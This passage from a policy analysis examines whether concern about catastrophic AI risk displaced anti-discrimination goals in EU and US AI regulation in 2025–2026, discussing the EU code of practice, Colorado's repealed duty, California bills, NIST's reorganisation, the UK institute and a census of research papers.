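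Much of the evidence of pressure dates from after the third draft, which weakens it. Torchio and Goodgeri cite press coverage of a Meta executive's complaints from February 2025, five weeks before the draft, but their sources on pressure from the US government and on privileged access date from late April. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recall a workshop participant who wanted fewer requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation, but that workshop also came after the draft. These accounts make pressure plausible but don't show what caused the March decision.

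Pressure alone also does not explain why the chairs dropped discrimination rather than another risk. Companies that mainly wanted lower costs would have gained more from weaker safety tests. Yet CDT found that the third draft strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessment, and CSET thinks the final safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chairs did make concessions on copyright and on how much companies must publish.

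American politics may also have contributed to the change. President Trump's January 2025 order against "engineered social agendas" in AI came seven weeks before the third draft and may have made some US companies reluctant to promise tests for bias. This is speculation, but if it is right, the change resulted partly from an open reversal of policy in Washington.

The most likely explanation is that pressure gave the chairs a reason to shorten the list, and the focus on catastrophe made discrimination the obvious item to remove. With that focus, the central question was what new things the most advanced models could do. Weapons and loss of control fit that question easily, while discrimination looked like an old harm that other laws already covered. Company frameworks reinforced this choice.

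Whether this counts as crowding out depends on the baseline. Gil Gasiola notes that the Commission's original proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and that lawmakers added them after the models attracted attention. Without alarm about powerful AI, there might have been no code in which to list discrimination, so by that baseline the goal of preventing it lost nothing. The second draft is the fairer baseline for a dispute over ranking, and compared with that draft the goal lost a mandatory assessment, although the chairs had warned that nothing in the draft was final.

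There is also little sign that people worried about catastrophe wanted discrimination removed. Experts from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, contributed to Torchio and Goodgeri's paper, which recommends adding discrimination. They may not have endorsed every recommendation, but their contribution fits poorly with the idea that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination were competing to get their risks listed.

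This is a fairly strong case that framing decided which goal lost out, but a much weaker one that a goal had to lose out because of concern about catastrophe. Records from the drafting could help distinguish these explanations. The Commission took minutes at workshops for model providers on the first draft and promised to share them with participants, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). It planned more workshops for January 2025, when companies were discussing the last draft that included discrimination. If the minutes show that companies specifically asked to remove discrimination, industry pressure deserves most of the blame. If companies asked only for a code that was shorter or cheaper to follow, the chairs made the choice through their reading of "systemic".

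## Competitiveness, state laws and delayed rules

The experts who made it optional to consider discrimination risks in the EU code relied on other laws to prevent discrimination. Within a year, the European Commission and the Trump administration had both cited competitiveness, the Commission in proposing to delay the most important of those laws and the administration in trying to block similar laws in American states.

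Congress tried preemption first. After the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025, senators shortened it to five years and then voted 99 to 1 to drop it from President Trump's tax bill. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025). Republicans circulated similar wording that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress did not pass it.

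### What the White House would block and spare

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complains that fifty sets of rules are costly, especially for start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. His only example of the last complaint is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The complaint about costs is about competitiveness, while the complaint about bias is an objection to the goal of preventing algorithmic discrimination, and so an open reversal of that goal.

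A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump turned to lawsuits and federal funding. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to federal broadband money left over after building networks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state versions. Such a standard could displace rules on both catastrophic risk and bias.

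In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House told Congress what a permanent law should do. The table compares the two documents.

| Kind of state law | Order of December 2025 | Recommendations of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's law is the example of what to stop | Block those that impose "undue burdens" |
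| Safety plans and incident reports from model developers | Consider a federal standard that overrides them | Block, because states should not regulate AI development |
| Penalties for developers when others misuse their models | Not mentioned | Block |
| Child safety | Spare | Spare generally applicable laws |
| Fraud and consumer protection | Not mentioned | Spare generally applicable laws |
| Placement of data centres | Spare, apart from general permitting reforms | Spare zoning laws |
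| The state's own use of AI | Spare | Spare |

The exemptions in the order limit only the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The March exemptions protect generally applicable laws, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material, which cover everyone whether or not they use AI. A state law written for chatbots that talk to children might not survive because it applies specifically to AI, although the White House also asked Congress to require safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use.

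Another of the March principles, which would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without AI, would particularly affect discrimination rules. An employer may lawfully rank CVs by hand without telling applicants how or testing the ranking for bias. A state that required notice and testing only when software does the ranking would arguably break this principle. Rejecting people because of their race would still be illegal, but applicants would lose rules that help them detect and prove such discrimination.

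Competitiveness does not explain all of the White House's goals in the document, which also included keeping data centres from raising household electricity bills, fighting AI scams aimed at older people, and protecting performers from digital replicas. But the White House asked for no new federal AI regulator, and for workers it recommended "non-regulatory methods" such as training. Members of national parliaments have expressed much the same preference in speeches about AI and jobs. Here the competitiveness frame affected which remedies the White House would accept more than which goals it named.

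None of this is a statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a state facing a lawsuit or a threat to its funding may back down before a court rules on the question.

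### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and the law never took effect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the Colorado AI Act "with reservations"; it is due to start on 1 February 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on amendments |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026 |
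| 11 December 2025 | Trump's order names the law |
| By May 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department have sued |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 |

The replacement drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination that the 2024 act would have placed on developers and users of high-risk systems. It also drops risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Duball explains in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, and relies on disclosure instead. Developers must describe the system's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, and how a customer should oversee the system.

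Colorado has also replaced joint and several liability with comparative fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Joint and several liability normally lets an injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the firms at fault, while under comparative fault each firm pays only for its own share. Developers are also liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

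EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repeals significant portions of the original law. The notice rules still have some value, because a rejected applicant who learns that software influenced the decision can look for evidence of bias and sue under ordinary civil rights law. But that evidence may be harder to find if nobody had to assess the software's impact beforehand. Enforcement also depends on rules the state attorney general must write, and a court stay was delaying the attorney general's action when LawFuel described the law.

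Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the repeal to scrutiny from both the federal government and the governor. The dates suggest the governor's scrutiny mattered more at first. When Polis signed the act in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, and asked legislators to revisit the law. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local governments. Trump's order came more than three months after that first delay.

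Federal pressure probably made a compromise more urgent. But the working group that broke the deadlock included lawmakers, the governor's office and the attorney general's office, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad bipartisan support. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, was a sponsor of both the 2024 act and its replacement. Supporters of the original seem to have accepted a weaker law rather than risk having none.

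Colorado is a stronger case of displacement than most in AI policy because *A*₀, the effort a goal would otherwise have received, is easy to estimate. Legislators had already written the duty and set a date for it to take effect. Some objections to the act had little to do with competition, since a town council could dislike the cost of compliance even if no other country were building AI. Still, concern about costs to industry was present throughout the dispute, and catastrophic risk played no visible part in it.

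### Frontier safety and automated decisions at work

Catastrophic risk seems more likely to have crowded out another goal in California. In September 2025 the state's legislature passed SB 53, the frontier safety law, and SB 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about software that helps decide things like pay and discipline, and barred them from leaving a dismissal to software alone. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later.

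The veto message does not mention catastrophic risk. Newsom shared the concern that such software can harm workers, but thought the notice rules would cover harmless tools without dealing directly with misuse. He also pointed to the state privacy agency's new regulations on automated decisions, and wanted to see how well they worked before adding a law. This may have been an excuse, but the regulations did exist. The state's Civil Rights Council had also issued regulations applying employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools, which took effect on 1 October, two days after Newsom signed SB 53.

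The bill histories don't suggest a trade either. Both bills passed both chambers, so SB 53 did not displace SB 7 from the legislative calendar, and Governor Newsom could have signed both. He might have felt he could defy the technology industry only so many times in one season, but on the day he vetoed SB 7 he signed a law on companion chatbots that the same industry had reason to dislike.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk than SB 53, partly because it applied to the largest models regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which covers the largest models, and vetoed SB 7, a bill on critical decisions. A consistent preference for one goal over the other can't explain both years. The number of businesses affected explains 2025 better. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, one of which, Anthropic,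 had endorsed it, whereas SB 7 would have covered employers throughout the state. Agreement on rules for frontier models is easier to reach because few companies have a reason to oppose them.

SB 53 also requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The earlier bill included a way to shut models down and regular outside audits, while SB 53 relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. New York weakened its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in a similar way. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, shortly after Trump's order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely.

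New York kept pursuing other goals in the meantime. On the day Trump signed the order, Hochul signed a law that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, a measure that actors' unions wanted. The main limit of this evidence is that bill histories include only introduced bills. If a legislator dropped a plan for bias audits because colleagues were busy with frontier models, the record would not show it.

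Illinois has since passed a frontier law as well. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Colorado's new law also relies on disclosure. In each case, governors worried about the burden on industry, and a duty to disclose replaced a duty to prevent harm. Concern about competitiveness weakened rules on catastrophe and discrimination in much the same way, although California's frontier law has at least taken effect.

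### A federal safety bill that would override state ones

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covers workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

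The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced that summer, is much narrower. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has no section on jobs or AI literacy. This is consistent with narrowing around an agreed priority, but the sponsors may have left those subjects for other bills.

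The bill's effect on state law is nearly the opposite of what Trump's order sought. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and control their own purchases, so a state could require an employer to test its hiring software for bias. On paper, the bill would replace state protections against mass harm with a federal version.

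Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, warned that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws on AI that endangers patients and consumers. It also noted that state laws would lose force immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. For example, a state might require every developer to disclose the known dangers of a medical chatbot. If a court decided that this was "risk transparency" of the kind the bill covers, a federal law aimed at catastrophic risks would override a state law protecting patients.

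In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. The bill therefore pursues catastrophic-risk and competitiveness goals together, and limits state authority in exchange. Trahan has since tried to reduce those limits with the "floor preemption" she proposed on 19 November, under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. That would remove most of the threat to other goals, although Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective.

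### The EU's postponed rules

The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. The part on AI postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. The rules require providers of these systems to check their data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight. They also require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system.

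| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's practical reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and that many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also presented the package as simplification that would help European companies compete, in line with a 2024 report on competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi.

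The Commission first proposed that the rules apply some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed, and reached a deal in May 2026. Companies gained certainty, but the hiring rules now won't apply until December 2027, even if the standards are ready sooner. Late standards explain why some delay was necessary, but they don't fully explain a fixed delay of 16 months.

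The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk stayed on schedule. An employer in the EU can therefore buy hiring software that the Act's bias checks don't yet cover, built on a model whose developer already has to assess the risk of biological weapons. Critics of safety priorities could reasonably say that safety has displaced protection against bias in practice. But standards bodies were responsible for writing the missing standards, while the Commission's independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, so one task did not obviously take people from the other. The high-risk rules also serve physical safety, since they cover medical devices and lifts, so the delay held back safety goals too.

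The package also advanced other goals. Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission also proposed letting more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. That would help prevent discrimination but somewhat reduce privacy, so the proposal involves a trade-off between two rights as well as deregulation.

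### Children, jobs and electricity bills

Child safety has done well even where competitiveness was the declared priority. Trump's order and the March recommendations both treat it separately from the rules they target, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect minors. On the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom signed a California law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and adds protections for children. He also vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots that day, so child safety advanced in a form that industry could tolerate. Colorado's legislators passed a chatbot bill in the same session that they repealed the duty to prevent discrimination.

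This protection has limits. The White House has directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah over state AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Utah bill would have required large AI developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. The administration opposed it anyway, which suggests a child safety rule is less secure when it places duties on the developers of the most capable models.

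Jobs and electricity prices also became harder for politicians to ignore as the November 2026 midterm elections approached. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 37 per cent had rated American leadership in AI as "critical". The race with China had not calmed worries about work, but the questions differed too much to tell whether people cared more about jobs or leadership.

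In Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, said AI would affect the elections mainly through affordability. Voters of both parties blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. Cassino thought the race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans, but said voters were not accepting a similar argument about higher energy prices and the war in Iran. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said in the same article that politicians use the race to "unlock" other policies, such as preemption and faster construction. Voters' concern about their electricity bills may limit that tactic more than any competing way of framing AI policy.

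Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). AI was still rarely the headline issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). These concerns rose while Washington was preoccupied with the race and, after the Hugging Face attack, with rogue AI. That is strong evidence that one or two agreed priorities don't always keep every other goal off the agenda. But discrimination is missing from WilmerHale's list. A goal can apparently recover without elite support if many voters feel the harm directly, and people rejected by a program often don't know that a program rejected them.

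Democrats won both houses, but new AI laws will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Trump could veto a bill restoring duties like the one Colorado repealed, and Democrats could block the broad preemption his administration wants. As long as neither side gives way, states can still write such duties themselves if they are willing to face the task force in court.

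## Agency frameworks, staff and research

An agency can drop a goal with far less notice than a legislature, by rewording a contract or leaving a post empty. Colorado's legislators had to vote in public to repeal the duty to prevent discrimination. The most important agency for American AI policy is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Its AI guidance is voluntary, but other rules refer to it. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, offered a defence to firms that followed NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

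### NIST's documents before and after 2025

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. It also warns that AI systems can harm the environment and worsen inequitable outcomes.

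President Biden created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023 to test models and write guidelines. Outside researchers who worked with it signed a partner agreement. In early March 2025, about six weeks after President Trump's Executive Order 14179, NIST sent them a new version. The old one had strongly encouraged them to find and fix discrimination based on gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. NIST now told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. B&T, a trade magazine, reports that NIST also dropped work on tracking misinformation and asked partners to "reduce ideological biases".

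Safety and fairness disappeared from the agreement together, so neither displaced the other. Dropping fairness was an open reversal, since the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order for imposing "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National. The removal of "AI safety" better fits the platform's other complaint, about competitiveness, that the order hindered innovation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance had said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios.

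But much of the institute's safety work continued after "safety" was dropped from its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the administration was planning that change in late May 2025, and that an early draft of the press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities. The Commerce Department instead chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI reproduces some of CAISI's tasks from the department's announcement, which were to be industry's main point of contact in government, measure and improve the security of AI systems, and make voluntary agreements with developers. Testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers continued as a matter of national security. Work on discrimination had no similar rationale under which to continue, although the March agreement had dropped it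 before the department rewrote the centre's tasks.

In July 2025, after inviting public comments, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This too was an open reversal, but NIST has been slow to carry it out. Its website still described the revised version as "in progress" in August 2026, and no new version appears to have come out by early December, more than 16 months after the order. The 2023 text, which includes fairness on its list, therefore remains official. The plan didn't name fairness or bias among the references to delete, so fairness might survive the revision, but with less support.

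In the meantime, NIST (2026) released a draft report in November 2026 on attacks against AI agents and ways to limit them. Security is easier to write about under this administration, and attacks on AI agents had become a more urgent problem, so the difference in speed doesn't show that NIST moved staff from one document to the other.

### Innovation as an extra goal

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that help it develop ways to measure AI. On 29 May 2026 it removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and announced a focus on innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

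The change at NIST looks more like crowding out than the March agreement does, because NIST added goals without renouncing the old ones. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that much of the earlier work will continue. Of the six task groups, one will restart work on chemical and biological security, and another will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The rest cover testing standards, evaluation methods, documentation and the limitations of generative AI. No group focuses on discrimination, although the one on risks and impacts could take it up.

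The wording of members' purpose has also changed. NIST set up the consortium to support "safe and trustworthy AI", but members may now publicly describe their aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They may not add their own statements, and NIST reviews any opinion articles they write about the consortium, so a member who thought the work was neglecting bias would have trouble saying so in public. NIST did not expect the consortium's activities to resume in earnest until August 2026, so there is little output yet to show how the groups divide their effort.

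A later change of wording had even less to do with priorities. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. CAISI became CAISSI, and the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have used the new term unevenly.

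In a federal document from late 2026, "superintelligence" may refer to an ordinary chatbot, so researchers who compare official texts will have to allow for the change in terms. A keyword count would appear to show a sudden rise in concern about machines that surpass humans, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss many of the newest documents.

### What "bias" came to mean

"Bias" has the opposite problem. Officials kept using the word while they changed what it referred to.

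| Text | What "bias" refers to | What officials wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Harmful bias that makes a system unfair | Measure it and manage it |
| Partner agreement before March 2025 | Discrimination by gender, race, age or economic inequality | Find it and fix it |
| Partner agreement, March 2025 | "Ideological bias" | Reduce it |
| Executive order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Partisan bias, defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" | Stop agencies from buying chatbots that display it |
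| Consortium task group, May 2026 | "Bias effects", alongside misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and weakness to attack | Make language models dependable for intelligence analysts |

Michigan Public (2025) reports that the July order called the ideas it targeted "an existential threat to reliable AI". Trump also promised that the government would buy only AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". A campaign against diversity programmes thus used the language of both sides of the 2023 dispute, existential threats from one and fairness from the other.

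The framework was meant to protect people such as job applicants and patients from bias, whereas the July order protects users from a chatbot's politics. A count of documents that mention bias would show steady interest from 2023 to 2026 despite this change. Political slant is a real fault in a model, and evaluators can test for it in a similar way, by swapping the names of two parties in a question instead of the names of two applicants. But a model could pass every test of political balance and still rank Black applicants lower.

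The last row of the table is weaker evidence of a change in meaning, because IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was already using the name "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" for this work before Trump returned to office. Officials also did not remove every term they disliked. NIST must take misinformation out of its framework, but under the group's remit it still studies misinformation for intelligence analysts.

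### The British institute

Britain is a clearer case of a safety priority displacing work on bias. In February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes this as the end of the institute's work on societal issues such as bias and disinformation.

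British ministers narrowed one institute's work to an agreed priority and named what it would leave out, but they had not turned against anti-discrimination law. The Equality Act 2010 still applies when an employer uses software to choose staff. The change therefore fits the definition of crowding out well.

The loss is hard to measure, however. The institute's early plans included testing models for their effects on society, but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said when announcing the new name that the institute's work would not change. If that was accurate, bias had been a small part of it. Other British regulators can examine how an employer or a bank uses a model, but they lack the institute's access to models before release. The most likely loss is therefore early testing for bias by people outside the company developing the model.

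Security was also not the only priority. In the announcement's headline, the government promised to "unleash growth". The reference to freedom of speech is odd because the institute never regulated speech. It may have been a response to American complaints about censorship, which Vance had repeated in Paris three days earlier. If so, British ministers were partly adjusting to an open reversal in Washington. Internal plans from 2024 with staff hours for each line of work would show how much the institute gave up.

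### Staff and money

In February 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Biometric Update put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The plan would also have cut 57 per cent of the staff running incentives for semiconductor factories and 67 per cent of those working on semiconductor research and development.

The administration was targeting employees on probation, usually those in their first year. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios could not tell whether officials targeted them because they worked on AI safety or because they were the easiest to dismiss. The semiconductor cuts favour the second explanation. Paying companies to make chips in the United States is a competitiveness policy, and an administration moving people from safety to competitiveness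 would be unlikely to start by dismissing so many of the people who ran that policy.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, reports that the centre received the same amount in 2024 and 2025. By comparison, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had a budget of about $455 million in 2024, though that covers all kinds of discrimination at work and very little of it concerns AI.

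The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

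By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. But NIST lists newer work by the centre on a Chinese model released that month, on preparing for incidents, and on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task such as making a weapon. ABC News quotes former officials who say the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

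By the autumn, loss of control was the closest thing Congress had to an agreed priority, but the NIST centre that tests for it had a flat budget and no permanent head. Concern about catastrophe therefore can't have taken much money or staff from NIST's other goals. While the budget is fixed, however, each new task the centre accepts takes money or staff from its other work. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passes it with a larger budget, the centre could take on new work without dropping old work.

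Extra funding may have a limited effect. The UK institute had roughly eight times as much money, and ministers still told it not to focus on bias.

### Enforcement under older laws

Most protection against biased AI in the United States still comes from civil rights law, so enforcement by the EEOC and the Justice Department may matter more than anything NIST writes. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules. These let people challenge a selection method that screens out one race or sex more than another, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify the method. Bias in software is usually unintended, as when a program learns from past hiring decisions to reject women.

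The order covers all civil rights enforcement and is not about AI, so it openly reverses earlier policy. It doesn't repeal Title VII, and rejected applicants can still sue, but a federal investigator can demand an employer's records more easily than an applicant can. The order probably weakened protection against AI discrimination more than any safety decision by AI officials did.

Old consumer protection laws can still reach the largest AI companies, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. By 1 October 2026 the agency had confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruiz, *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*). Later that month CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios then reported that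 the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other companies.

Congress had passed no new law to make this possible. The investigation also combines goals that critics often treat as rivals, since one set of demands covers both dangerous incidents and the handling of personal data. In the capacity model, this overlap is *s*, the share of effort on a priority that also serves other goals. The FTC is still investigating, however, and has not yet shown that either company broke the law.

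None of the reported demands concerns discrimination, although the FTC has used the same power against it before. In December 2023 the agency secured a five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging, among other things, that the system made more false matches in mostly Black and Asian areas. In July 2026, under new leadership, the FTC argued that federal regulation could override a state law like Colorado's. The agency still has the power to act on biased AI, but its leaders are using that power for other things. They may be responding to the Hugging Face attack, which would fit the idea that safety crowds out other goals, or they may simply share the president's view of bias rules. A new bias case against a company during the safety investigation would be evidence against both explanations.

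### Research on racial harm

If agencies stop studying discrimination, they will depend more on academic research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) measured how much of that research deals with race. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It then checked whether safety or ethics was really a goal of the paper, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

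| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Papers that name Black communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

Silva argues that safety has come to overshadow ethics, and safety did overtake it in 2025. But research on race grew faster than the conferences did, while safety grew faster still. A falling share of the combined field is different from crowding out, though ethics might have grown even more if safety had not attracted so many researchers and so much money. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025.

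Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the study mention race in their abstracts. None makes race a central topic or names Black communities. Eleven per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. About 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while 0.4 per cent use audits and 1.1 per cent use data from participants. Most work that documents racial harm is published elsewhere. More than half of the 254 papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the study.

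This separation can hide useful evidence. Several of the 254 papers found that filters for toxic language, or training models to behave well, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the papers described them in ethical terms, so officials who require such filters and consult only safety researchers might never hear about them.

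Some of the gap results from Silva's definitions. Under its instructions, the model put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics category, so the safety category was bound to contain little about race. Silva acknowledges this and adds measures that do not depend on the categories. By one of these, only 3 of the 254 papers on race describe the harm in safety terms. That is a better test, but researchers who study discrimination have little reason to describe it in those terms. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety, which includes robustness and explainability, and counted almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at a similar set of conferences.

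The classification has other limits. A second model matched 98 per cent of the decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, but agreement on whether those concerns were a real goal of the paper was much lower after allowing for chance. Abstracts also leave out much of what a paper covers. The study excludes workshops, journals and companies' own reports, where much safety research appears. That may partly explain why only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Even so, with so few papers on catastrophe, the safety field is unlikely to have made it the focus of academic AI research.

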